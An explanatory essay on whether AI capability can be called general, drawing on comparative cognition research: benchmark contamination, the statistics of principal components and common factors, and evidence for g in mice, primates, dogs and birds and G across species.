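# Lessons from animal cognition research for judging whether AI capability is general

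## What "general" can mean, and how test scores are used to show it

Comparative psychology, or comparative cognition, is the experimental study of the minds of different species. Researchers give tasks to apes, crows, dogs, mice, bees and cuttlefish, and try to infer from the results what each animal can do and how. Researchers now also give psychological tests to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In both fields, they want to infer from a subject's success on some tests what it can do on others, including tests nobody has thought of yet.

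Someone who says that a chimpanzee or a computer program has general ability usually means that its success will extend beyond the tests it has already taken. Psychologists have used statistics to support such claims about people for more than a century, and they later applied the same statistics to animals. "General" can mean several things, and whether the claim holds depends a good deal on which meaning is intended.

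### Why testing AI resembles testing animals

Crows drop nuts onto roads and come back for the cracked ones. They may have learned that cars crack nuts, or they may have been dropping nuts from a height since long before there were cars, and roads happen to be hard. An observer would see the same thing either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* uses this example to introduce the field's basic method. To learn more, an experimenter has to check whether approaching cars change what the birds do, while allowing for other things that could matter, such as the season and the distance to the nearest nut tree. The two explanations also lead to different predictions, since a bird that has learned about cars might wait for traffic, while one with a fixed habit would keep dropping nuts on an empty road.

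Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, argue that people who test AI systems face the same difficulty that animal psychologists faced in the early twentieth century. A test designed for human adults can make a capable subject look incapable if it fails because of something unrelated to the ability being tested. The test can also make an incapable subject look capable, as with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioners.

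The comparison between the two fields has limits. An evaluator can copy an AI system, run it a thousand times on one item and sometimes look at its internal workings, which nobody can do with a crow. But humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor six to eight million years ago, which gives some reason to suspect that similar behaviour in the two species has similar causes. That reason doesn't apply to AI systems, which share no ancestry with people.

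Most of the AI systems at issue are large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text by predicting the next piece of it. Developers then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT was the first such chatbot that the general public could easily use, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review. Its competitors include Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Developers and outside researchers compare these models mainly by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems. A score is usually the percentage of problems the model answers correctly.

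AI models learn from so much text that their training data may include a benchmark's problems or answers, which researchers call contamination. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a 2025 lecture to a machine-learning conference, Mitchell judges that this happens rather frequently. She also describes a subtler form, in which a model can piece together the answer to a new question from similar questions in its training data. Animals also come to the laboratory with past experience, but they cannot have read a description of their test.

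Mitchell's wider complaint is that a model's benchmark score rarely predicts what the model can do in the real world. That was a judgement on the models of 2025, but the logical point behind it applies in any year. A score on a fixed set of problems is evidence about other problems only if there is some further reason to think that a model that solves the first set will also tend to solve the others.

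### Four claims in one word

In February 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist who argued that current AI systems are generally intelligent. It informally defines a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. A pocket calculator does not qualify, despite its superhuman arithmetic. Readers soon objected in the comments under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the piece by the philosophy website Daily Nous. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence requires a system to transfer knowledge across domains and to form and pursue new goals in novel situations. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough look-up table could in principle produce all the right outputs without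 any intelligence, so how a system reaches its answers matters too.

These people could agree about every test score and still disagree about whether an AI has general intelligence, because they do not all require the same things of it. They make at least four different claims.

Breadth is success on many tasks, and it is what the definition in the *Nature* comment asks for. Whether an agent seems broad depends on how one counts tasks, even though breadth looks like the easiest of the four to check. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) describes two hypothetical agents with the same average score, 0.625, over six tasks. The first gets something right on every task and the second fails two tasks completely, so the first seems broader. But when the same items are sorted by difficulty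 and subject area, the second seems broader. It handles the easy items consistently and does worse on the harder ones, while the first gets every item in one of the four subject areas wrong, including the easy ones.

Test scores share a common factor when subjects who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues stress that this factor describes how subjects in a group differ from one another and does not measure how general any one of them is.

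Flexibility means success on new kinds of problem. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) treats reasoning and flexible behaviour as central to general intelligence, and uses digging wasps to illustrate its absence. A wasp performs a sequence of actions to measure a hole before placing a larva inside with some prey. If interrupted at any stage, it starts again from the beginning. The behaviour looks thoughtful until something unusual happens. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives people as an example of the other extreme, because they build skyscrapers and moon rockets although their distant ancestors never faced such problems. Its writers concede that they cannot define this idea of generality formally.

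Humanlikeness means succeeding by the same means as people. Mitchell's group tested for it by giving grid puzzles to OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models, all since superseded, and asking for both the answer and the rule behind it. When the models answered correctly, they stated the rule the puzzle's designer intended about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. This evidence is indirect, because a subject may not have used the rule it stated, but the benchmark score would not show a gap of this kind.

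One of these claims can be true of a program when the others are false, as a made-up case shows. Suppose an engineer builds a program out of six separate solvers, one each for mazes, counting dots, matching shapes, recalling pictures, sorting cards and stacking blocks. Each solver gets 95% on its own test, so the program has breadth, at least over those six tests. It lacks flexibility, because it has no solver for a new task such as a jigsaw puzzle. It is not humanlike either, because its maze solver tries every possible route in turn, at a speed no person could match. Looking for a common factor requires more than one program, so suppose fifty engineers build their own versions and buy the six solvers from unrelated suppliers. A version with a good maze solver is then no more likely than any other to have a good dot counter, and there is no common factor.

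Suppose all the solvers are poor, so that no version scores above 20% on any test, and the six solvers in each version share one camera. Versions with sharp cameras score close to 20% on every test, and versions with blurry ones score about 5%. Scores on the different tests are then almost perfectly correlated, even though all fifty versions do badly on every test.

A program can also have only flexibility or only humanlikeness. A learning program with no stored skills might fail all six tests at the first attempt but master any puzzle, including the jigsaw, after an hour's practice. A program that does long multiplication column by column, and forgets to carry where schoolchildren do, may be very humanlike but unable to do anything else.

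An animal or a model that has one of the four properties may well have others, but each has to be shown separately. Most of psychologists' statistical evidence concerns the common factor, so this section explains how they infer one from a table of scores.

### From correlations to a first component

The correlation, *r*, measures how closely a group's scores on two tests are related. To calculate it, researchers express each score as its distance from the group's average on that test, in units of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. A score one standard deviation above average becomes +1. Researchers then multiply each subject's two numbers together and average the products over the group. The correlation is positive when subjects who are above average on one test tend to be above average on the other, and its maximum is 1. It is 0 when a high score on one test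 doesn't help predict whether the other will be high, and negative when high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other.

A correlation of 0.3 is modest. Subjects who score one standard deviation above average on the first test will typically score only about 0.3 standard deviations above average on the second, and the first test accounts for 9% (0.3 squared) of the variance in scores on the second.

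When scores on every pair of tests in a battery (a set of different tasks for the same subjects) correlate positively, psychologists call this a positive manifold. For example, in *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, 217 Ecuadorian adults took 11 tests, and all 55 pairs correlated positively.

A researcher can then compress the table by replacing each subject's six scores with one weighted sum. The weights that preserve as much as possible of the differences between subjects define the first principal component. Researchers often use this method with animals. In *Dopamine D1 receptor density in the mPFC responds to cognitive demands*, the experimenters measured how fast each mouse learned several tasks, correlated the results, extracted the first component and gave every mouse a score on it. This score is much like a weighted average of the mouse's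 standardised results. It ranks the mouse against the others in the sample, and would change if the sample changed.

Researchers report how much of the total variance the component takes up, variance being the square of the standard deviation. When every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*, and *r* is not negative, anyone can work this out by hand. Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so *k* tests have a total variance of *k*. Because the tests are all alike, the best weights are equal. The plain sum of the scores has a variance of *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*: every test contributes 1, and every test paired with every other contributes *r*. The method requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1, which makes each weight 1/√*k* and divides the variance of the sum by *k*. That leaves 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, and as a share of the total:

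share of the first component = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

Six tests that all correlate at 0.3 give (1 + 1.5)/6, or 42%. Six tests with no correlation at all give 1/6, or 17%.

So the procedure produces a first component from any table of scores, and a share of 17% for six tests is not evidence that they are related. (In a small sample, chance alone will push the share somewhat above 17%, because the method picks the direction with the greatest spread.) The share also depends on the number of tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.3, six tests give 42% but a hundred give only 31%. The 42% figure can also make the six tests seem more closely related than they are. Each test accounts for only 9% of the differences in scores on any other, so a researcher who knows one score can predict another only poorly.

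Real correlations are never all equal, but the formula is a decent guide. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, which uses data from a very large British health study, correlations between tests of reasoning and mental speed ranged from 0.300 to 0.405. For four tests, the formula gives 48% at the bottom of that range and 55% at the top, and the researchers found 55%.

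They also fitted a common factor to the same four tests, and it accounted for only 40%. The two figures differ because a principal component includes some of the variation specific to each test, including measurement error, while a factor model is meant to exclude that variation and estimate only what the tests share. In the example of six tests at 0.3, the component accounts for 42% and a single common factor for 30%. Published percentages come from both methods, so anyone comparing a figure for mice with one for people or AI models needs to know which method produced each.

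### Spearman and the human figure

The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported the positive manifold in 1904. At one English preparatory school, he compared boys' standing in Classics, French, English and mathematics, and found correlations of 0.64 to 0.83. More surprisingly, standing in all four subjects also correlated, at 0.45 to 0.66, with a boy's ability to tell which of two tones was higher. Spearman inferred that all branches of intellectual activity share some common function. Psychologists now use *g* for the common factor among individuals of one species.

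The observation has held up well. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes how the psychologist John Carroll re-analysed more than 400 twentieth-century studies, some of them by researchers who had reported finding no general factor. The tests correlated positively in every study, and a general component accounted for around 40% of people's differences in performance, sometimes more. The usual range for people is 40 to 50%. The rest comes from abilities that only similar tests share, such as memory or speed, from skills specific to a single test, and from error. *g* also depends little on the choice of tests. When a large group of people take two different batteries of varied tests, they rank in much the same order on both general factors.

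A human exam is informative beyond its own questions partly because people who do well in one subject tend to do well in others. An employer who sees a good result in one subject can therefore reasonably expect somewhat better than average work in another. Applying the same reasoning to an AI model assumes that this pattern also holds among AI models, which needs to be checked.

Even in humans, the percentages don't show what causes *g*. Deary and colleagues treat *g* as a thoroughly replicated statistical finding whose meaning nobody yet knows, and several rival mechanisms could produce it. For this reason, Burkart and colleagues use "psychometric intelligence" for whatever *g* estimates and "general intelligence" for reasoning and flexibility. They think the evidence closely links the two in humans, but they want researchers to establish the link in other animals, which can only begin once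 a positive manifold has been found in the species.

A general factor does not always appear. In *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits*, pheasants took four tests, and the correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.24, most of them too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The first component explained 35% of the variance, compared with the 25% expected from four unrelated tests. The visual discrimination test also had the opposite sign from the other three on this component, so birds with high scores on the component tended to be worse at telling visual patterns apart.

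## A common factor among individuals of one species

Most of the evidence for *g* in animals comes from laboratory mice, much of it from Louis Matzel's laboratory at Rutgers University. Experimenters can test mice in large numbers, control their past experience, and drug or train them to see whether their scores change. Mouse studies have therefore gone furthest in testing whether the common factor reflects learning or something else, such as health or boldness.

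### One mouse study, step by step

Matzel, Wass and Kolata (2011), in *Individual Differences in Animal Intelligence*, describe how their group began in 2003 by testing 56 mice on five learning tasks. The mice came from an outbred strain, whose members differ genetically. Most laboratory strains are so uniform that their scores would have shown little variation to correlate.

The group wanted tasks with as little in common as possible apart from learning. In fear conditioning, a thirsty mouse hears a sound before a shock to its feet, and the experimenters later measure how much the sound alone makes it stop what it is doing. In passive avoidance, the mouse has to learn to stay put, because moving off triggers noise and light. In the Lashley maze, a hungry mouse learns a route to a food pellet. In odour discrimination, it learns which smell leads to food. In the water maze, it swims and has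 to use landmarks outside the pool to find the way out. *Deletion of PEA-15 in mice is associated with specific impairments*, a study of mutant mice, lists the demands of each task. Three tasks rely on something unpleasant, including one that rewards keeping still, and two rely on food. A mouse that is just hungrier than the rest, or a stronger swimmer, has an advantage in only one or two of the tasks.

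All the mice could eventually master every task, so the experimenters scored how quickly each one learned. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and the first principal component accounted for 38% of the variance.

That looks almost identical to the human figure of 40% or so, and Matzel and colleagues make a good deal of the match. But the share depends on the number of tests, and the formula from the previous section can be run backwards to allow for this:

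average correlation = (*k* × share − 1) / (*k* − 1)

If the first component accounts for 38% of the variance across five mouse tasks, the average correlation between tasks is about (5 × 0.38 − 1)/4, or 0.23. This is a ceiling, because the first component is the weighted sum that captures the most variance, and the plain average of the correlations can only be equal or lower. For a battery of twelve human tests in which the first component accounts for 40%, the same calculation gives about 0.35. So the mouse tasks are on average more loosely related than the human tests, although the first component's share of the variance is nearly the same.

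The result has held up within the laboratory. *A Dopaminergic Gene Cluster in the Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Performance* reports 41 to 42% in two separate batches of 30 mice. An analysis of 241 mice found a general factor with narrower ones beneath it, including one for spatial tasks. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) gives the range for Matzel's experiments as 38 to 43%. Figures from other laboratories are lower. Galsworthy and colleagues got about 30% in 2002 from a battery that mixed wet and dry tasks. Locurto and colleagues ran a similar battery in 2003, but their cognitive tasks did not all load in the same direction on the first component, so they described the results with three factors.

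The evidence for a common factor is weaker still in wild mice. Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, tested 143 animals in South Africa on watching a moving spot of light, opening lids, escaping from a box, learning and then relearning which door was open, and getting round a transparent barrier to food. No two tasks correlated significantly. The first component accounted for 20.4% of the variance, compared with the 17% expected from six unrelated measures. Matzel's five scores at Rutgers all measure speed of learning, while most of the striped-mouse scores do not, so the Rutgers work may have found a general factor only in learning. Matzel's group first called it "general learning ability".

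### Ruling out health, fear and curiosity

A mouse that is healthy, alert and unafraid might do well at everything without being a better learner. Matzel's group therefore compared the learning scores with 31 other measurements, including balance, running speed, swimming speed, sensitivity to pain, and signs of fear such as freezing. Fitness, movement and the senses had no detectable relationship with the common factor, and the signs of fear had only a weak and inconsistent one. But mice that explored the exposed parts of a raised maze, which mice usually find stressful, tended to learn faster.

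This left the possibility that bold mice simply run into the things worth learning sooner, in which case the supposed *g* would be boldness. The group tested this by making mice bolder. In *Pharmacological Modulation of Stress Reactivity Dissociates General Learning Ability*, Grossman, Hale and colleagues (2007) gave mice an anti-anxiety drug, chlordiazepoxide. The treated mice had lower levels of stress hormone and explored more, but they learned none of the tasks faster. This result is not conclusive on its own, because drugs of this kind can also impair learning, which could have cancelled out any benefit of boldness. A second experiment avoided this problem by making mice bolder without a drug. Twelve days of exposure to unfamiliar surroundings made them more exploratory for at least a month, but their learning scores did not improve.

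So boldness is correlated with fast learning but does not cause it. Grossman and colleagues suggested that a taste for novelty causes both. By 2011 Matzel and colleagues preferred the reverse explanation, that fast learners get used to the safe part of a new place sooner and so move on to the exposed parts sooner.

Training working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, raised the learning scores. Matzel and colleagues had mice alternate between two eight-armed mazes to collect food. The mazes shared the same landmarks, and the mice had to remember which arms they had already emptied in each. Mice that made fewer errors tended to learn faster on the standard battery. The group then trained other mice on the double maze for weeks, and these mice did better across six learning tasks. They also got better at ignoring distracting smells or lights, while mice that spent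 as long in a single maze did not improve as much. Matzel and colleagues treat a causal link as only a possibility, and they mention that other researchers have criticised the methods of similar work on people. Even so, an intervention that changes performance on several tasks at once is better evidence than another correlation would be.

The group also tested whether fast learners do better at harder tasks. They built a maze that forks repeatedly, with 14 places where food might be, and put food in a random few of them each day. The efficient way to search is to finish one side before starting the other. Among 31 mice, the length of the run before the first wasted visit correlated at 0.60 with the learning score. The correlation was still 0.51 when the experimenters blocked one of the paths, which would have disrupted a mouse following a fixed route. Matzel and colleagues acknowledge that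 remembering where it has been helps a mouse here as much as reasoning does, so they devised another task. They taught 41 mice that each of several toy animals signalled food under a particular partner toy. They then showed the mice a toy they had never seen, and let them search among familiar toys and one unfamiliar one. A mouse that reasons by elimination should go to the unfamiliar toy. Fast learners made fewer errors (a correlation of 0.44). But a mouse that likes unfamiliar objects would go there too, and fast learners had shown an interest in novelty in the earlier experiments, so the maze is the better evidence.

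### Monkeys, chimpanzees and rotated factors

In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) tested 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small monkeys, on 11 tasks ranging from telling quantities apart to grabbing a swinging raisin. In their statistical model, every task correlated positively with the general factor. These correlations, called loadings, were small, from 0.25 to 0.54, so the factor accounts for between 6% and 29% of the differences on any one task. The fact that they were all positive is weak evidence for a general factor, because the model calculates each loading as the square root of a share of variance, which cannot be negative.

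In a separate, more informative check, the researchers used each monkey's overall score to predict which of two monkeys would do better on a task, and were right 64.5% of the time. The overall score includes the result being predicted, which raises the accuracy expected by chance above 50%, so they ran the same procedure on random scores for comparison. Only 2.4% of these 10,000 simulations did better than the real data. Tamarins therefore probably have a common factor, but a weak one.

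Two studies of chimpanzees reached different results. Esther Herrmann and colleagues reported in 2010 that the scores of 106 chimpanzees on 15 tasks formed two factors, one for spatial problems and one for the rest. *Chimpanzee intelligence is heritable* (2014), by William Hopkins and colleagues, used a modified version of the same battery with 99 chimpanzees. According to *When half of a quarter is all, or at least mostly*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, this version had 13 tasks and the analysis produced four principal components, the first explaining 23.6% of the variance and the next largest 11.7%. The first component is the candidate for chimpanzee *g*.

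Much of this disagreement can come from how researchers analyze the test results. Suppose a group of animals takes two memory tests and two discrimination tests. Every correlation is positive, at 0.5 between tests of the same kind and 0.2 between tests of different kinds. The first principal component weights all four tests equally and explains 47.5% of the variance. The second explains 27.5% and contrasts memory with discrimination, so an animal scores high on it by being better at one than the other. Without further analysis, a researcher will report a general factor.

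Many analysts then rotate the components, replacing them with two new mixtures that together account for the same 75%, chosen so that each test loads heavily on one and hardly at all on the other. Before rotation, every test in the example has a loading of 0.69 on the first component. Afterwards, the memory tests load 0.86 on one new factor and 0.12 on the other, and the discrimination tests do the reverse. Each factor accounts for 37.5%, and there is no longer a general factor, although every individual's scores are the same as before.

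Orthogonal rotation, the usual kind, also forces the new factors to be uncorrelated. But animals' averages on the two memory tests correlate at 0.27 with their averages on the two discrimination tests. To see this correlation in the factor analysis, the analyst has to let the factors correlate and then look for a further factor above them.

Grouping tasks in advance can hide a common factor in a similar way. Herrmann's team chose tasks about either the physical or the social world, and wanted to compare how abilities divide up in chimpanzees and young children. Researchers who look for the separate abilities that best describe a set of scores will find separate abilities, and they still have to check whether those abilities correlate. Two clusters can coexist with a weak general factor, as they do in the example, so Herrmann's two factors do not refute Hopkins's single factor.

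Hopkins and colleagues found genetic correlations between different cognitive traits, which suggests that some of the same genes affect more than one trait. Rotation alone would not supply this kind of evidence. The researchers also estimated the heritability of the first component at 0.538, meaning that inherited genetic differences account for about 54% of the variance in it among these chimpanzees. The component covers about a quarter of the variance in test results, so, as Language Log pointed out, this comes to roughly 13% of the total. Newspapers nevertheless took the estimate to mean that chimpanzee intelligence is mostly genetic.

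### Which tests, and how many animals

Rotation has also made the evidence on dogs harder to interpret. In *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024) note that most earlier studies of dogs found several separate abilities and no general factor (*g*). But those studies had rotated their factors, usually orthogonally, and never checked whether the factors correlated. One exception, a study of border collies, found some evidence for a general factor above the narrower ones, though it used only three tasks, one of them unreliable. Bognár and colleagues gave seven tasks to 129 dogs of many breeds, looked for a hierarchy, and reported finding one.

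The choice of tests matters at least as much as the choice of method. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* (Soravia, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reports a single factor that explained 59.5% of the variance in scores on three tests among 38 wild pied babblers, a southern African bird. This is higher than most human results, but with only three tests the figure would be 33% even if they were unrelated. Two of the tests also used the same wooden block and pair of lids. A bird first learned which shade of lid hid a mealworm, and a day later it had to learn that the mealworm was now under the other shade. Soravia and colleagues warn that one narrower ability, such as learning associations, could produce a single factor across tasks like these, so they avoid calling it general intelligence.

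A single factor may emerge even when the tasks are too similar to test general ability. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* reports that one factor accounted for 36% of the variance in pheasants' performance across tasks that all involved learning colours.

Flaim and Blaisdell found a common factor in pigeons in one analysis but not in another. They tested 22 birds on associative learning, relearning, memory and reaction time, although some birds did not complete all four. When they included every test, there were two components, and neither had positive loadings on all the measures. They then left out reaction time, because they could not separate the time a pigeon took to decide from the time it took to peck, and all the remaining measures loaded positively on the first component. But reaction time is consistently, if weakly,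 related to *g* in people, and a common factor that appears only when one test is excluded is a fragile result.

van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, measured how fragile such results can be. They gave nine tasks to 31 young pheasants, then analysed all nine together and every possible selection of six. To decide whether a factor was real, they shuffled the scores among the birds 1,000 times, which destroys any true relationship between tasks, and counted a factor only if it was larger than in 95% of the shuffled tables. The full battery had no such factor. Of the 84 selections of six, 14 did, and the factor explained 28 to 35% of the variance. A researcher who had happened to choose one of those 14 could have published a pheasant *g*.

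Shuffling is especially useful when there are few animals. With 20 animals, chance correlations typically raise the share of variance explained by the first component of six unrelated tests from 17% to around 30%. Many bird studies have samples of about that size or smaller, and many report a first component not much bigger. An extremely high figure is also hard to take at face value. In the corvid study *Waiting for a better possibility*, one component explained 93.4% of the variance over five tasks, which implies an average correlation of about 0.92. Any two of the tasks would have ranked the birds almost identically. For most animal tests, one would expect less agreement than that even between two runs of the same test.

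### How strong the average correlation is

The table converts the percentages from four of the studies back into correlations, which are easier to compare. The conversion treats each percentage as the share of variance explained by a first principal component. The last column again gives an upper limit.

| Animals | Number tested | Measures | First component | Share if unrelated | Average correlation, at most |
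|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory mice, 2003 | 56 | 5 | 38% | 20% | 0.23 |
| Wild striped mice | 143 | 6 | 20.4% | 17% | 0.04 |
| Chimpanzees, 2014 | 99 | 13 | 23.6% | 8% | 0.17 |
| Pied babblers | 38 | 3 | 59.5% | 33% | 0.39 |

The chimpanzee figure, which looks much the weaker beside the laboratory mice, turns out to be fairly close to it.

In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) collected 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures and found an average of 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. The interval excludes zero, so animals that do well on one test tend to do slightly better on others, but one score accounts for only about 3% of the variance in another. Poirier and colleagues call this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals, and argue that reducing such data to components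 can create spurious results.

The average correlation of 0.185 conflicts less with the more enthusiastic literature than it seems to, because the two sides largely agree about the numbers and disagree about how impressive they are. If six tests all correlate with each other at 0.185, the first principal component explains 32% of the variance, which is well within the range that individual studies have presented as evidence for *g*. Other researchers later extended the same dataset and fitted a general factor, which accounted for 30% of the variance.

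What remains uncertain is how much of the weakness lies in the tests. Psychologists call a test reliable if subjects get similar scores when they take it again, and an unreliable test cannot correlate strongly with anything. Spearman worked out the relationship:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.37 will show up as 0.185. Animal tests may well be that unreliable. Banerjee and colleagues found low reliability in some of the tamarin tasks they repeated, and van Horik and colleagues found little consistency even between different versions of similar tasks. The true average correlation could therefore be much closer to the human average. It could also be lower than 0.185 if researchers have been more willing to publish batteries that produced a common factor.

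Noise is unlikely to explain every failure, though. Among the striped mice, better problem-solving and better inhibitory control (going around the barrier instead of pushing at it) were each associated with longer survival through the dry season. Those scores must have reflected real differences between the animals, yet they did not correlate with each other.

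## A common factor across species

Researchers who compare species want to know whether, for example, chimpanzees do better than lemurs at everything or only at some things. They average each species' scores on each test and correlate the averages across species, so each species counts as one data point however many of its members the researchers tested. If species with a high average on one test tend to have high averages on the others, a common factor can summarise the pattern. Burkart and colleagues call this factor *G* to distinguish it from *g*, the factor among individuals of one species.

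Either factor can exist without the other. Suppose chimpanzees average 80% on both a memory test and a maze, while lemurs average 40% on both, but within each species, individuals with good memories are no better at mazes than the rest. That would be *G* without *g*. Now suppose that within each species, individuals who do well on one test tend to do well on the other, but chimpanzees as a species are better at memory and lemurs are better at mazes. That would be *g* without *G*. So the weak evidence for *g* in most animals doesn't settle whether *G* exists.

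### Ranking primates in the laboratory

In *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006) searched the literature up to early 2001 for experiments that allowed a fair comparison between primates. They grouped the species into 24 genera (sets of closely related species, such as the macaques) and found usable results from 30 procedures, covering nine kinds of problem, none of them social. In one kind, the animal had to move a piece of food along a bent wire, which sometimes meant pushing it away first. In others, it had to work out which of several crossed strings led to food, pick the odd one out of three objects, or remember where an experimenter had hidden a reward.

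Scores from different procedures have no common scale, so Deaner and colleagues converted them to rankings. They then fitted a statistical model that gave each genus one overall score, plus a bonus or penalty for each kind of problem. For example, a genus with a special talent for memory would get a large bonus on memory problems. No bonus or penalty differed reliably from zero. The overall scores did differ, and the great apes ranked above every other group of primates.

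The best-known number from this study, 85%, is the share of comparisons in which the overall scores put two genera in the right order (194 of 229, or 84.7%). Guessing would get about half right. A table in Burkart and colleagues' review instead gives the 85% as the share of variance that *G* explains. Deaner and colleagues point out that models of this kind do not readily yield a share of variance, so the figure should not be compared with the 40% or so for human *g*. It is also a measure of fit, since the same comparisons were used to estimate the overall scores, and even random rankings would produce a figure somewhat above 50%.

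Some of the rankings were based on little data. In a memory experiment from 1932, orangutans, chimpanzees, gorillas and gibbons were each ranked on the performance of a single animal. Some animals had also taken part in more than one experiment, so a few exceptional individuals might have made a whole genus look good. Deaner and colleagues repeated the analysis with each animal counted only once, and the model still got 88.6% of the remaining 166 comparisons right. This supports the overall differences between genera, but the absence of specialisations is less certain, because they are hard to detect when most genera appear in only a few procedures. Deaner and colleagues expected that more data would reveal some.

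### Counting reports of clever behaviour

Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, counted published reports of primate behavior instead of using laboratory tests. They searched more than 4,000 articles spanning 75 years for examples of innovation, learning from others, tool use and extractive foraging (getting at hidden or embedded food). They took their figures for tactical deception from an earlier compilation. Sixty-two species had a report in at least one of the five categories.

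All ten correlations between the five measures were positive, ranging from 0.51 to 0.74. The first principal component accounted for 65% of the variance, whereas it would account for 20% if the measures were unrelated. The 65% is not really comparable with the much lower figures from studies of individual mice or chimpanzees. As Burkart and colleagues note, the first component takes up more of the variance when the subjects differ more from one another, and this sample ran from lorises to chimpanzees. Pooling many observations of a species also averages out the quirks of individual animals.

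Another complication is that shared ancestry can exaggerate the link between abilities. If chimpanzees and bonobos are both good at two things, they may have inherited both from one ancestor, so they may not be two separate cases. Reader and colleagues used a standard correction, which checks whether two abilities changed together each time lineages split. This reduced the first component's share from 65% to 53%. By the formula used earlier for mice, 53% implies an average correlation of at most 0.41, which is still substantial.

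More persuasively, these scores agree with the laboratory rankings. Across 18 groups of primates, the *G* from published reports accounted for 36% of the differences in Deaner and colleagues' overall scores, or 23% after the correction for ancestry. Published anecdotes and laboratory tests are prone to different errors, so those errors are unlikely to explain much of the agreement. Burkart and colleagues cite as further support an analysis in which one factor explained almost 62% of the variance among primates, but it used largely the same reports and so adds little independent evidence. Studies of birds have found that innovation, tool use and learning performance are also correlated across species.

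### Self-control and brain size

In *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), MacLean, Hare and colleagues organised new experiments in which laboratories around the world used the same procedures. They tested 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds on one or both of two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal first learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenters then switched to a transparent tube, and the animal had to go round to the end again instead of reaching straight for the food and bumping into the wall. In the A-not-B task, the animal found food under container A three times, then watched an experimenter move the food to container B. It passed if it searched B first.

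Among the 23 species that took both tasks, species' average scores on the two correlated at 0.53 after a correction for ancestry. Both tasks are meant to measure self-control, so this correlation can't show that a common factor underlies many abilities. But primate species with higher combined self-control scores also tended to score higher on Reader and colleagues' *G*. In a small sample of species, Burkart and colleagues found that the combined self-control score accounted for about two thirds of the variance in the earlier laboratory rankings.

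Brain volume explained between 43% and 60% of the differences across species in cylinder scores and combined scores, whereas brain volume relative to body size explained only 3% of the differences in combined scores. Reader and colleagues had also found that *G* increased with three of their four measures of brain size. A link with brain size would suggest that *G* reflects something about the animals, not just how researchers chose and counted their data.

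The Asian elephant was an exception to this link. It had the largest brain in MacLean and colleagues' sample but the lowest score on the A-not-B task, and brain volume correlated strongly with A-not-B scores only when the researchers left the elephant out. Larger animals also tend to have larger brains. Across all species, a model using brain volume fitted the combined scores only slightly better than one using body mass, by less than the margin researchers usually require to prefer one model over another. Brain volume was clearly the better predictor only among primates.

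Birds are a bigger problem for absolute brain size as a predictor. MacLean and colleagues tested very few of them, and *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016) reports that these three species of the crow family matched great apes despite having much smaller brains. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* (2017) cites this result as evidence that absolute brain size may not be the best predictor when comparing distantly related species. MacLean and colleagues had anticipated this because bird brains are organised differently from primate brains.

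There is also some doubt about what the tasks measure. Psychologists often define self-control as giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, but the cylinder task only requires an animal to hold back a movement. *The comparative science of "self-control"* (2015) praises the project's scale but argues that its results give no insight into how self-control evolved. A 2025 reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, found that only monkeys and apes scored reliably above chance on the A-not-B task, although the sample included very few species from some of the other groups.

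### Giving individuals of several species the same tests

Esther Herrmann's team, whose analysis of chimpanzees produced two factors, had designed their tests to compare species. Some of the 16 tasks in their 2007 Primate Cognition Test Battery involved physical problems, such as tracking a hidden reward, judging quantities and choosing a suitable tool. The rest involved social ones, such as following someone's gaze, understanding pointing and learning a solution by watching. The team tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 human children aged about two and a half.

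The children and the chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, and both did better than the orangutans. On the social tasks, the children did better than both groups of apes. If humans at that age were more intelligent in general, they should have been ahead on both kinds of task. The researchers took the result as evidence that humans have specialised social skills, which then help them acquire other skills.

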